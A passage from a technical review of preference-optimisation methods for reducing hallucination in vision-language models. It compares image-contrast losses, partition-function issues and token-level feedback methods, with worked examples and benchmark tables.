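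Human judges also compared Bunny's answers on MMHal-Bench after MDPO training with its answers after DPO training. They rated the MDPO answer as better or equally good on 89% of the questions and worse on 11%. Unlike DPO, MDPO also improved as the number of training pairs grew.

### Removing what the answer describes

A random crop may keep the object the answer describes, such as the red cup, and cut away only the chair. Later methods therefore alter the objects relevant to the answer. An early example is V-DPO (Xie and colleagues, 2024). According to *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025), V-DPO repaints key parts of the picture with a generative model and contrasts the original with the repainted version for the same answer. V-DPO also uses classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation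 that, like M3ID, amplifies an input's effect on a prediction.

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Entity-Centric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduces EMPO, which makes contrasting images by editing individual objects. GPT-4o-mini lists the objects in the question and answer, and an object detector finds them in the picture. Stable Diffusion 2, an image generator, then deletes 30% of these objects or replaces them with plausible alternatives. In the table photograph, it might erase the cup or turn it into a fork. CLIP is then used to check that the edit worked.

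EMPO adds up three DPO losses. The image loss compares the original and edited pictures for the same answer, as in MDPO. Another compares the original question with an altered one, again with the answer fixed, and the last is the usual comparison of two answers. Within each loss, the words that name the selected objects get a weight of 0.7 and the other words 0.3. The table shows LLaVA-1.5-7B trained on RLAIF-V's pairs:

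| Training | Object HalBench, response level | MMHal-Bench, hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3% | 52.7% |
| DPO | 19.1% | 36.6% |
| EMPO | 7.2% | 25.6% |
| EMPO without the image loss | 10.8% | 34.4% |
| EMPO without the question loss | 8.5% | 30.9% |
| EMPO without the answer loss | 11.2% | 32.1% |

In the last row, a model that never compared two answers still hallucinated less than one trained with plain DPO, so contrasts in the input can account for much of the improvement. Removing the extra weight on object words changed little (7.5% on Object HalBench). Wu and colleagues say EMPO reduces hallucination on this benchmark by 85.9% compared with DPO, but their table gives a reduction of about 63%. The larger figure roughly matches the comparison with the original model. They report no coverage scores, so it is unclear how much detail answers lose with EMPO. On the perception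 part of MME, a test of general ability, EMPO lowered the score from 1,497 to 1,390, though DPO lowered it further, to 1,357.

Several studies have compared ways of making the rejected image. In the EMPO study, deleting or replacing objects worked better than cropping, adding noise or choosing a random image. Feng and colleagues also got the best results by removing key content. Cropping, rotating and masking 30% of the picture in blocks all did worse. They attribute this to how much relevant content these methods leave in the image.

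*MCM-DPO* (2025) compared types of rejected image for training a model that writes alt text, the short descriptions that screen readers read aloud. It used CIDEr, which scores overlap with reference descriptions and doesn't directly measure hallucination. Noisy images gave the best score (208), followed by crops (205), black images (200), random images (195) and rotated images (191). The paper concludes that rejected images should generally resemble the original. Rotation fits that rule badly, because rotated images scored lowest even though they still contain nearly everything the answer mentions. All these results seem better explained by a different rule, that the rejected image should keep the scene but lose the evidence for the answer. Noise can partly do this by hiding detail while leaving the layout visible.

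### Shortcuts in the images, and pairs that work both ways

Changing the image rules out shortcuts based on wording, but it creates new ones. If the rejected image is always noisy, a model can learn to give any detailed answer a lower probability whenever the picture looks noisy, without checking details such as the colour of a cup. *Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025; a different group from EMPO's) makes this objection to cropped and noisy images. Repainted pictures have a similar weakness if the generator leaves traces that the model can detect.

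They first measured the probability an LVLM assigned to 1,000 captions when given a matching picture, a contradictory picture and no picture. On average, the captions were most probable with no picture and least probable with the matching one. A model that ignored pictures would have assigned the same probability in all three cases, so the picture evidently affected the output, but in the wrong direction.

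Their method, S-VCO, gives each picture an answer of its own. One photograph might show a red cup and its counterpart a blue cup, with a matching answer for each. For the original picture $m$ and its answer $y$, S-VCO uses two losses, with ∅ standing for no image:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attend}} = -\log\sigma\big(\hat r(m,x,y) - \hat r(\varnothing,x,y)\big)$$
$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reject}} = -\log\sigma\big(\hat r(\varnothing,x,y) - \hat r(m',x,y)\big)$$

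The first rewards the model for giving "red" a higher probability with the red cup than with no picture, and the second for giving "red" a lower probability with the blue cup than with no picture. S-VCO then swaps the roles, so that the blue cup becomes the right picture for the answer "blue". A model that rejects pictures because they look edited will therefore be wrong half the time.

The training set, MVC (Minimal Visual Contrasts), has about 11,000 pairs of images that differ in an object, an attribute, a count or a position. Wu and colleagues took the pairs from existing collections and kept those with a similarity above 0.7 under a CLIP-type encoder and below 0.5 under DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone. The first condition selects pairs that are hard for LVLMs, and the second discards pairs in which the edit changed too little. They used GPT-4o to turn the original captions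 into questions and answers.

| Hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57% | 46% |
| DPO on VLFeedback | 65% | 48% |
| MDPO on VLFeedback | 57% | 42% |
| DPO on MVC | 53% | 38% |
| MDPO on MVC | 56% | 38% |
| S-VCO on MVC | 46% | 35% |

Much of the gain comes from the data. Plain DPO on MVC did at least as well as MDPO on either dataset. S-VCO improved on that by seven points for one model and three for the other, or about seven and three answers on a 96-question test. With the newer model, training in only one direction gave a hallucination rate of 39%, so symmetry seems to help, though the difference is only about four answers. Ordinary fine-tuning on both halves of every pair left the rate at 46%, so seeing more correct answers wasn't enough without the contrast.

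### Why the partition functions no longer cancel

In ordinary DPO, the β log Z terms cancel because both answers share one input. With two images there are two different Zs:

$$r(m,x,y) = \hat r(m,x,y) + \beta \log Z(m,x)$$
$$r(m,x,y) - r(m',x,y) = \hat r(m,x,y) - \hat r(m',x,y) + \beta \log \frac{Z(m,x)}{Z(m',x)}$$

MDPO, EMPO and S-VCO all leave out the last term. This amounts to assuming that Z is the same for both inputs.

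The earlier cup example, in which β and the reward for "red" were both 0.1 and Z was 1.687, shows the effect of the assumption. Suppose the rejected image shows a blue cup, so the reward is 0.1 for "blue" and 0 for "red", and the reference model gives "blue" a probability of 80%. Z for this image is then 0.2 + 0.8e = 2.375. The true reward for "red" differs by 0.1 between the two images, but the implicit rewards under the best policy differ by 0.134. The gap of 0.034 comes from the omitted term, 0.1 × log(1.687/2.375) = −0.034.

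Liu and colleagues worked out how the omission affects training. If $u$ is the margin that the loss uses and $c$ is the omitted term, the weight on a pair should be σ(−(u + c)) but is σ(−u). At the start of training, $u$ is 0 and every pair has a weight of 0.5, but a pair with a $c$ of 1 should have a weight of 0.27. The omission keeps the direction of each pair's update the same but changes its size and when the updates stop, so some pairs influence the shared parameters too much and others too little. Deng and colleagues consider the term too difficult to estimate directly.

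One could drop the claim that the loss follows from DPO's reward model. Wu and colleagues lean toward this view when they describe S-VCO as contrastive training and reject the idea of a "preferred" image. The anchor loss doesn't follow from the Bradley-Terry model either, and it still helps. Symmetry may also reduce the problem, because swapping the roles of the two images inverts the ratio of Zs and so reverses the sign of the omitted term.

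### Comparing two answers on each image

SymMPO, the method from Liu and colleagues, restores the cancellation. It pairs each image with its nearest neighbour in the dataset, as measured by CLIP, and obtains a good answer for each. With $y$ for the first image's answer and $y'$ for the neighbour's, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = -\log\sigma\big(\hat r(m,x,y) - \hat r(m,x,y')\big) - \log\sigma\big(\hat r(m',x,y') - \hat r(m',x,y)\big)$$

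Each comparison uses one image, so its two $Z$ terms cancel exactly. The loss also removes the benefit of the text shortcut that motivated image contrasts, because only a preference that changes with the image can lower both parts of the loss. If a model raises the implicit reward of $y$ by 1 regardless of the image, the margin on the first image rises to 1, but the margin on the second falls to −1, and the total loss rises from 1.386 to 1.627.

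SymMPO also penalises the squared difference between the two margins, on the grounds that two similar images should produce preferences of similar strength. It keeps the ordinary DPO loss and the anchor. To create the answer pairs, Liu and colleagues first had an open LVLM describe each image in detail. DeepSeek-V3 then compared the trained model's answers with that description, and wrote a good answer from the claims that matched it and a bad one from the claims that didn't.

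They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on the same 21,400 image-question pairs with each method:

| Training | Object HalBench, response level | MMHal-Bench, hallucination rate | AMBER, yes/no accuracy | HallusionBench, single questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5% | 56.2% | 71.8% | 41.7% |
| DPO | 12.9% | 49.0% | 71.3% | 40.2% |
| MDPO | 19.9% | 50.0% | 80.6% | 42.8% |
| SymMPO | 19.5% | 42.7% | 82.6% | 44.3% |

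SymMPO beats MDPO in every column, but by two points or less outside MMHal-Bench. It also changes the rejected image and adds the margin penalty, so not all of the improvement comes from correcting the mathematics. In another comparison, SymMPO did better than MDPO with cropped, noisy, synthetic and similar images, but worse with black ones. The result for black images makes sense because SymMPO needs a meaningful answer for the second image, and a black image has none.

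Plain DPO does best on Object HalBench by a wide margin, including with the 13-billion-parameter model. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the automatic descriptions, which can be unreliable about fine detail. But DPO used answers built from the same descriptions, so they would also need to explain why the errors hurt image contrasts more. Image contrasts may help more with questions about a picture than with long, unprompted descriptions of it. The results on AMBER's yes/no questions fit this explanation, since DPO slightly lowered accuracy and both other methods raised it by about ten points.

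### Putting both images in one input

IC-VCO, from Deng and colleagues, gives the model both pictures at once. The question ends with an instruction such as "respond based on the first image", and the loss compares the answer that fits that image with the answer that fits the other:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{multi}} = -\log\sigma\big(\hat r(M,\hat x,y) - \hat r(M,\hat x,y')\big), \qquad M = [m, m']$$

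Here $\hat x$ is the question with the added instruction. Both answers share the input $(M,\hat x)$, so the partition functions cancel, and the model can compare the pictures directly. A second loss points to the other image and reverses the preference.

In normal use, an LVLM is usually given only one picture, so IC-VCO also trains with ordinary single-image DPO and transfers what the model learns from the two-image input. When the two-image version ranks a pair correctly and more confidently than the single-image version, an extra loss pulls the single-image version towards that confidence. Removing this loss lowered the average score over five benchmarks from 63.35 to 63.04, and removing all the single-image training lowered it to 62.69. During training, the two-image version was right 8.4 points more often when the target picture came second. Deng and colleagues randomise the order, and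 the bias hardly carried over to the single-image version.

They also tested the effect of the mismatch in partition functions by comparing plain DPO with a version that contrasts two images for the same answer. The image-contrast version scored 1.97 points lower than plain DPO with synthetic images and 0.56 points lower with closely edited ones.

This fits the mathematical objection. The more alike two pictures are, the closer the ratio of their Zs should be to 1, and the less harm ignoring it should do. But plain DPO trains the model to judge which of two answers suits a picture, which is what it has to do in use, while the image-swapped version only trains it to judge which of two pictures suits an answer. This less direct training could lower the score even if the Zs were equal. Synthetic images also offer more shortcuts than edited ones, which could widen the gap.

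Deng and colleagues ran a similar test with both pictures in the input. They compared one answer under the instructions "first image" and "second image", instead of two answers under the same instruction. This also lowered the score, but by less. Neither test shows that adding an image loss to DPO is harmful. MDPO adds one, and it scored higher than DPO alone in the same study.

### Editing one detail at a time

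Even symmetrical pairs can be too easy to tell apart. When SymMPO picks a neighbouring photograph, the two scenes may differ in dozens of ways, and any one difference is enough to match each answer to its image. A picture generated from a caption has the same problem, because the caption leaves out most of the background and the generator fills it in. Deng and colleagues argue that models then learn from the overall style and scene, which are easier to pick up than a small detail such as the colour of one cup.

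They built a set of pictures that differ in one detail:

1. A large LVLM, QwenVL-Plus, reads the question and both answers and plans an edit. If the rejected answer contains a clear hallucination, the edit makes it true. If the rejected answer says "a blue cup", the cup in the picture turns blue. Otherwise the edit contradicts a detail in the chosen answer.
2. The same model rewrites the chosen answer to fit the new picture and changes as few words as possible.
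3. An image editor, Qwen-Image-Edit, alters the picture. White padding keeps its proportions, so the unedited parts stay aligned with the original.
4. QwenVL-Plus checks the result, fixes small errors in the text and discards failed edits.

About 91% of the examples remained, or 19,453. In 15,738 of them the edit made a hallucination true, and in the other 3,715 it contradicted the chosen answer. Editing takes about 14 seconds per picture on one NVIDIA H20 GPU, or more than 80 hours for the whole set.

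The edited pictures have an average CLIP similarity of 94.72 to the originals, compared with 72.88 for synthetic ones. During training, the model ranked pairs with edited pictures correctly less often, so these pairs were harder. The language model can't learn from an edit that the vision encoder doesn't detect, which is why S-VCO's filter also required a visible difference. Edits with high similarity scores can still be detectable, because a single score for the whole picture may hide a change that is clear in a few of the image patches the LVLM receives.

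Using edited pictures instead of synthetic ones raised IC-VCO's average from 62.83 to 63.35 on LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave and from 66.26 to 66.82 on the newer LLaVA-OneVision. The other methods in the study improved too, some by as little as 0.08 points, but all these gains are modest for so much extra work.

### When most of the answer is still true

An image loss can also penalize correct text when the edit to a picture is small. If the edit removes only the red cup, the description of the bowl, the broccoli and the table is still accurate, but the loss lowers the probability of the whole description for the edited picture. *HII-DPO* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes models overcautious and erodes useful knowledge.

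Their own method, HII-DPO, uses altered images without contrasting them in the loss. It finds an object in a photograph with a detector and covers it, repeating this until the detector no longer finds the object. The LVLM then describes the covered picture ten times. If at least five descriptions mention the hidden object, such as a covered sink in a kitchen, the method adds the picture to the training set. Yang and colleagues call these pictures hallucination-inducing images. The LVLM also supplies the preference pairs, each made of two single sentences, as in SENTINEL. HII-DPO compares the two sentences on the same covered image, so the partition functions cancel.

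They also tried the covered images as rejected images in an MDPO-style loss and added them to SENTINEL's training data. The fourth column below gives the share of descriptions that mention the hidden object, measured on their own test of covered images. The last two columns are general question-answering tests.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Object HalBench, response level | AMBER, answers with a hallucinated object | Hidden object mentioned | VQAv2 | ScienceQA |
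|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.7% | 35.5% | 68.6% | 78.5% | 66.8% |
| SENTINEL | 5.5% | 14.6% | 38.8% | 78.4% | 69.2% |
| HII-DPO | 4.0% | 13.5% | 18.8% | 77.8% | 68.6% |
| SENTINEL with image contrasts | 1.5% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 77.0% | 67.9% |

The image contrasts gave by far the lowest hallucination rates. A model could do well on the hidden-object test by learning that a covered patch means an object is missing, but rates also fell on Object HalBench and AMBER, whose photographs have no such patches. The loss in general ability was small. ScienceQA accuracy stayed above its level before training, and VQAv2 accuracy fell by 1.5 points. Yang and colleagues say that the model's answers also became shorter, but they give no coverage scores, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from leaving things out.

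IC-VCO avoids part of this difficulty by computing the single-image preference only from the tokens that describe the edit, which Deng and colleagues can mark because the two answers differ in just a few places. If the cup changes colour, for example, the calculation includes "red" and "blue" but leaves out the words about the broccoli. Removing this restriction lowered the average score by only 0.25 points and raised accuracy on AMBER's relation questions by two points.

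## One judgement for many tokens, and feedback on parts of an answer

Unlike IC-VCO's edited pairs, most preference data doesn't mark which tokens matter. It contains only a single judgement about which answer is better.

Suppose an LVLM describes the photograph of the table in 60 tokens, and an annotator rejects the answer because tokens 41 and 42, "salt" and "shaker", name an object that isn't there. DPO pushes down the probability of all 60 tokens, weighting each token's gradient by the same factor, β σ(−margin), even though 58 of them (97%) are correct. Deciding how much to reinforce or discourage each token is the credit-assignment problem. If the chosen answer is a separately written description, nothing in the pair shows that "salt shaker" was the reason for the rejection.

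The proportions in this example are realistic. In *BALTO*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied a text-only model answering financial questions and found that hallucinated tokens made up 2.77% of an answer on average (median 1.87%). Yet 94.7% of the groups of eight sampled answers contained at least one hallucinated answer. A judge that rejects every answer with a mistake therefore rejects a lot of correct text.

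### Why minimally edited pairs already localise the signal

The problem is much smaller when the chosen answer is an edited copy of the rejected one. Suppose it has "red cup" in place of "salt shaker" and is otherwise identical. The margin is a sum over token positions:

$$\text{margin} = \beta \sum_i \big(\ell_i^{w} - \ell_i^{l}\big), \qquad \ell_i = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

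The first 40 tokens are identical, so $\ell_i^{w}$ and $\ell_i^{l}$ cancel exactly throughout training, as do their gradients.

From token 43 onwards, the same words follow different text, so their contributions to the margin cancel only approximately. The model predicts "chair" after "a red cup in front of a" in one answer and after "a salt shaker in front of a" in the other. If training raises the log-probability of "chair" by 0.10 in the chosen answer and by 0.04 in the rejected one, then with β = 0.1 that word adds 0.1 × 0.06 = 0.006 to the margin. If the log-probability of "red" rises by 2 and that of "salt" falls by 3, those two words add 0.5. The edited words contribute most of the margin, but the 18 later tokens still have some influence. That influence grows the more the edit changes the model's predictions for those tokens.

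Cancellation helps little when two answers diverge early. If one begins "The image shows" and the other "On a table", almost every token contributes to the loss. This is another reason to rewrite an answer, or to compare single sentences after a shared text as SENTINEL does, despite the greater risk of likelihood displacement.

### DPO as learning a value for each token

DPO can in principle solve the credit-assignment problem by itself. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, treat writing as a series of decisions, with each token as one decision. Let $s_i$ be the prompt and the text before token *i*, and let $V^*(s_i)$ be the value of that state, meaning roughly how much reward the best policy can still obtain from there, less the KL penalty. If $r_i$ is the reward for the token itself, the best policy satisfies

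$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid s_i)} = r_i + V^*(s_{i+1}) - V^*(s_i)$$

A token's implicit reward is thus its own reward plus the change in value it causes. When these implicit rewards are summed over a whole answer, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the total reward minus the value of the starting state. That starting value corresponds to β log Z(x), and it also cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared.

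The earlier cup example shows how this locates a mistake. Let β be 0.1, and let an answer earn a reward of 0.1 at its end if it contains no hallucination. Just before "salt", the reference model has a 40% chance of finishing without a hallucination, which gives the state a value of 0.052. Writing "salt" makes a hallucination-free answer impossible, so the value falls to 0 and the word's implicit reward is −0.052. "Shaker" gets 0 because the mistake has already happened. If writing "red" instead made a hallucination-free answer certain, its implicit reward would be 0.1 − 0.052 = 0.048. The ideal policy's implicit rewards therefore identify the word that caused the mistake, even though the actual reward arrives only at the end.

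Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO can represent any per-token reward, up to differences that don't affect which answers people prefer. They also tested a 2.8-billion-parameter text model trained to summarise Reddit posts. In a summary of a post about a job offer, they changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the job from entry-level to management. The trained model's implicit rewards changed mainly at these two errors. Choosing high-probability summaries with a five-way beam search also raised the model's win rate by 10–15%, which suggests that its token values are informative. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell. The evidence on credit assignment is limited to a few illustrations, and Rafailov and colleagues call for a larger study.

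The token-level version of DPO from this derivation has the same loss as ordinary DPO, with each answer's log-probability written as a sum over tokens, so it produces the same updates from the same data. The loss is the same whether a margin of 1.0 comes entirely from "red" and "salt" or from a slight preference for the chosen answer's phrasing spread over every token. The theory describes what a model could learn from enough comparisons, but it doesn't identify which token in a given pair is wrong. A separate KL penalty on each token wouldn't either, since it only limits how far the predictions can move.

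Over many pairs, the training updates on correct phrases can average out, because a phrase like "a bowl of broccoli" will appear in both chosen and rejected answers, whereas a frequently hallucinated object will appear mostly in rejected ones. This averaging takes a lot of data and works least well for rare mistakes. The alternative is fine-grained annotation, in which people or other models mark the wrong parts of an answer.

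### Rewarding and penalising marked passages

Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2023) created an early dataset of this kind, M-HalDetect, in *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*. They had InstructBLIP, an open LVLM, write four descriptions for each of 4,000 COCO images. Ten annotators, who had passed a training course with at least 85% accuracy, divided the 16,000 descriptions into passages and labelled each passage as accurate, inaccurate, analysis or unsure. "Analysis" covers subjective comments, such as that a street captures the bustle of urban life.

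Their training method, fine-grained DPO, needs no answer pairs. Each passage *s* has its own loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \begin{cases} -\log\sigma\big(\hat r(s)\big) & \text{if the passage is accurate} \\ -\log\sigma\big(-\hat r(s)\big) & \text{if it is inaccurate} \end{cases}$$

Here $\hat r(s)$ is the implicit reward of the passage, given the image, the question and the preceding text. In the 60-token answer, training would lower the probability of "salt shaker" and raise the probability of the text on either side. The loss for accurate passages is the anchor loss with δ = 0, applied to part of an answer. Like the anchor loss, it does not follow from the Bradley-Terry model.

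Human judges then checked new descriptions of 50 images. Excluding analysis, the truthful share of the text rose from 71% to 83%, so the false share fell by 41%, from 29% to 17%. The initial 29% is far above the 3% in the 60-token example, partly because annotators mark whole phrases and partly because early LVLMs hallucinated a lot. Gunjal and colleagues did not compare their method with ordinary DPO, so the result doesn't show how much the finer labels contributed.

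Treating analysis as inaccurate removed the benefit, leaving 70% of the text truthful. InstructBLIP often ends a description with a sentence of analysis, and Gunjal and colleagues suspect that discouraging this sentence made the model continue with details that weren't visible in the image. They also noticed that descriptions became slightly more generic after training.

Li and colleagues address the balance between reward and penalty in BALTO, their method for text models. BALTO builds on GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a prompt and scores each one relative to the group. GRPO normally applies one score to every token of an answer. BALTO instead has a language model check each factual claim against a reference document and find the smallest part that is wrong. If an answer has $N^-$ wrong tokens and $N^+$ tokens in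 correct claims, the credits are

- −1 for each wrong token,
- $N^-/N^+$ for each token in a correct claim,
- 0 for all other tokens.

Suppose 20 of the 60 tokens belong to correct claims. "Salt" and "shaker" get −1 each, and each of the 20 tokens gets 2/20 = +0.1, so the credits add up to zero. With penalties alone, a model could improve its score by saying less, while a fixed reward for each correct fact would encourage padding. Here, an answer with no false claims gets no credit, so adding safe facts to it brings no gain.

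On three text benchmarks with two Qwen3 models, BALTO was more faithful to the reference documents than the best competing training method in all six settings, by 3.1 percentage points on average. A combined score for faithfulness and informativeness rose by 2.7 points. Li and colleagues also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that BALTO's updates are less noisy than GRPO's if four times the average of $(N^-)^2$ is smaller than the number of tokens. With 60 tokens, the guarantee applies if two are wrong ($4 \times 2^2 = 16$) but not if four are wrong ($4 \times 4^2 = 64$).

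This study doesn't show the same gain for images, and checking a claim against a photograph is a different task from checking it against a document. BALTO and fine-grained DPO can both make "salt shaker" less likely, but neither can directly make "red cup" more likely, because those words are not in the answer.

### Correcting the passages

RLHF-V supplies the missing words. Its chosen answers are the human-corrected versions of about 1,400 answers from Muffin, a 13-billion-parameter LVLM. Yu and colleagues also gave the corrected passages more weight in the loss. If $u$ is the set of unchanged tokens and $c$ the set of corrected ones, they replace the log-probability of an answer with

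$$\frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{i \in u} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) + \gamma \sum_{i \in c} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\Big], \qquad N = |u| + \gamma |c|$$

The weight γ is 5, so the two wrong tokens in the 60-token answer would have 14.7% of the total weight (10 of 68 units), compared with 3.3% (2 of 60) in ordinary DPO. Dividing by $N$ stops longer answers from counting for more. It also makes the margin much smaller, so pairs influence training for longer.

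RLHF-V's full recipe begins with ordinary fine-tuning on VQAv2, a set of human-annotated questions about images. For the results below, people checked each answer to 146 prompts for hallucinations.

| Training | Any hallucination | Objects | Positions | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Muffin) | 74.7% | 33.6% | 16.4% | 26.0% |
| Fine-tuning on VQAv2 only | 65.1% | 34.3% | 17.1% | 17.1% |
| With plain DPO on the corrected pairs | 57.5% | 21.9% | 11.6% | 11.6% |
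| With the weighted loss (RLHF-V) | 55.5% | 21.9% | 7.5% | 14.4% |

The 34.8% reduction that Yu and colleagues advertise is in object hallucinations. For hallucinations of all kinds, the reduction is about 26%, and more than a third of that came from VQAv2. The weighted loss accounts for only two percentage points, or three answers out of 146. It did better than plain DPO on positions and worse on numbers, so this test gives little reason to prefer it.

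Cancellation helps explain why the weighting adds so little. The pairs differ only in the corrected passages, so plain DPO already concentrates on them. The weighting can even weaken the cancellation slightly. If the correction of "salt shaker" had three tokens instead of two, $N$ would be 73 for the chosen answer and 68 for the rejected one. The shared opening would then have a weight of 1/73 in the chosen answer and 1/68 in the rejected one, so about 7% of its effect would not cancel.

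The corrections seem to matter more than the weighting. Muffin reached about the same hallucination rate with 200 corrected answers as with 2,200 ranked pairs from LLaVA-RLHF. Some of this advantage may come from training on on-policy text, since the corrected answers were Muffin's own and the ranked ones came from LLaVA. When Yu and colleagues trained LLaVA on Muffin's corrected answers, its hallucination rate fell by only 5.9% in relative terms.

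*Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) automates the corrections in a method called HSA-DPO. GPT-4 and GPT-4V label a small set of answers sentence by sentence, giving the type of each hallucination, a reason and a severity score. The score is 1 for a minor error, 2 for a noticeable one, and 3 for one that changes a reader's understanding of the scene. An open large vision-language model trained on these labels then finds the errors in new answers, and LLaVA rewrites the answers to remove them.

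The loss uses the average severity $S$ over all the sentences of the rejected answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HSA}} = -\log\sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - S\,\hat r(y_l)\big)$$

If the description of the table has four sentences and the one with the salt shaker scores 3, $S$ is 0.75. If that sentence scores 1, $S$ is 0.25. The loss reduces these fine-grained labels to one number that multiplies every token of the rejected answer. This number distinguishes bad answers from worse ones but doesn't identify which words are wrong.

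The factor $S$ also means that the upward and downward pushes on shared tokens no longer cancel unless $S$ is 1. With $S$ = 0.75, a quarter of the upward push on the 40 shared opening tokens remains, much as if the loss included a weak anchor. An $S$ above 1 would push those correct tokens down. For most answers $S$ is probably below 1, because sentences without errors score 0, so the loss usually pushes the rejected answer down less than plain DPO does. ACPO deliberately reduces this downward push and gets better results than DPO without severity labels. Xiao and colleagues' main ablations don't include a run with a constant factor, which would show whether severity itself helps.

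| LLaVA-1.5 | Object HalBench, response level | AMBER, answers with a hallucinated object | AMBER, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.3% | 36.4% | 51.0% |
| Rewriting without detecting errors first | 42.1% | 32.4% | 52.1% |
| Coarse feedback from GPT-4V | 17.0% | 27.3% | 53.6% |
| Detected errors, plain DPO | 6.7% | 15.5% | 47.8% |
| Detected errors, severity factor (HSA-DPO) | 5.3% | 13.4% | 47.3% |

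As with RLHF-V, fine-grained information helped far more in constructing the pairs than in weighting the loss. Most of the improvement came from telling the rewriting model what was wrong. The severity factor lowered the Object HalBench rate by 1.4 points, or about four answers if the test had the usual 300. For Qwen-VL-Chat, the factor lowered the rate from 14.3% to 11.0%. The method improved relations and actions only slightly, probably because few of the training pairs contain errors of those kinds. Coverage was about six points lower than with coarse feedback, so shorter or more cautious descriptions may explain part of the gain.

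### Scoring only the changed phrases

A loss can also use only the changed phrases, rather than giving them extra weight. Sarkar, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2025) did this in HALVA, described in *Mitigating Object Hallucination in MLLMs via Data-Augmented Phrase-Level Alignment*. They took correct answers about images and replaced some phrases with plausible false ones, such as "black dress" for "white shirt". The replacements came from objects that often occur together and from a language model's suggestions, so they resemble guesses from a language prior. This gave 21,500 pairs.

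For each replaced phrase, let $P_c$ be the model's probability for the correct version and $P_h$ its probability for the false one, each given the preceding text of its own answer. The loss, averaged over the phrases, is

$$-\log\frac{P_c}{P_c + P_h} = -\log\sigma\big(\log P_c - \log P_h\big)$$

The right-hand side has the form of the DPO loss, with β = 1, no reference model and only the phrase's tokens in the sum. If the model gives "red cup" a probability of 20% and "salt shaker" 30%, the loss is −log 0.4 = 0.916. At 40% and 10%, it falls to 0.223. The other 58 tokens have no term in this loss, so it no longer matters that terms after an edit cancel only approximately. A KL penalty on a set of correct answers keeps the model's other predictions close to the original model's.

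With LLaVA-1.5-7B, HALVA lowered the share of captions with a hallucinated object (CHAIR_s) from 50.0% to 41.4% and made the average caption about 8% shorter. HA-DPO, which applies DPO to whole answers, reached 38.2%. On MME-Hall, the hallucination part of MME, HALVA raised the score from 648.3 to 665.0, while HA-DPO lowered it to 618.3. With the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, HALVA lowered CHAIR_s much less, from 47.2% to 45.4%.

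Sarkar and colleagues argue that a loss on whole answers pulls the model away from its original state and damages its general abilities, and that a phrase-level loss avoids this. The MME-Hall scores are consistent with this, but HA-DPO and HALVA also use different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. HALVA also trains on injected errors, which is a weakness it shares with POVID.

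### Finding the wrong tokens automatically

Human labels are expensive. Xiao and colleagues put the cost of 16,000 preference pairs at $4,800 with human annotators (30 cents per pair), $1,600 with GPT-4V (10 cents) and $600 with their own pipeline (about 4 cents). Human annotators took more than 20 seconds per pair, while the pipeline took 5 seconds, plus 5.7 hours to train its models.

Labels from a detector are useful only if the detector is accurate. Gunjal and colleagues' detector, trained on M-HalDetect, classified 79.2% of sentences correctly. It reached 83.9% on shorter passages, but only when given the exact boundaries of each passage, which would be unknown in practice. Xiao and colleagues report 86.9% for their detector on the passages of MHaluBench, compared with 84.6% for GPT-4V assisted by other tools.

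Fu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *TLDR*, trained a reward model that gives each token a probability of being correct. The model is an LVLM with a small added output layer. To get labels without annotators, they had a text-only Llama model make minimal edits to correct captions and answers, such as changing one duck to four, and labelled the changed tokens as wrong. The edits cover eight kinds of error, including positions, attributes, counts and text in the image.

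The two versions of the model labelled 98.6% and 98.9% of tokens correctly, but more than 95% of the tokens were correct, so a model that labelled every token as correct would also score above 95%. Average precision on the wrong tokens, which measures how reliably the model ranks them above correct ones, was only 41.3 and 45.7 out of 100. An accuracy of 98.9% means about 0.7 mislabelled tokens in a 60-token answer that has only two wrong tokens. The test errors were also synthetic, and an LVLM's own mistakes may be harder to detect. Even so, Fu and colleagues report that the highlighted tokens made human annotators three times as fast at correcting captions.

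Scarce errors also make a detector harder to train, because it can do well by rarely flagging anything. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) counters this in TokenHD, a set of detectors for text-only answers to maths and science problems. If 3% of an answer's tokens are wrong, each wrong token gets a weight of 0.97 and each correct one 0.03, so the two groups count equally. The training labels combine the judgements of four language models, with more weight for the more reliable ones.

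TokenHD's smallest detector, with 0.6 billion parameters, raised the F1 score for wrong tokens on a standard maths test from 9.9 to 63.6, above the 55.1 of QwQ-32B, a much larger reasoning model. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 64.6, so size made little difference to F1 on that test. The small detector wrongly flagged about 5% of the tokens in error-free answers, compared with 1.3% for the large one. At 5%, a 60-token answer would have three false alarms, more than the number of wrong tokens in the example. Min and colleagues used GPT-5 and o3 to label the test answers, so the scores partly measure agreement with those models.

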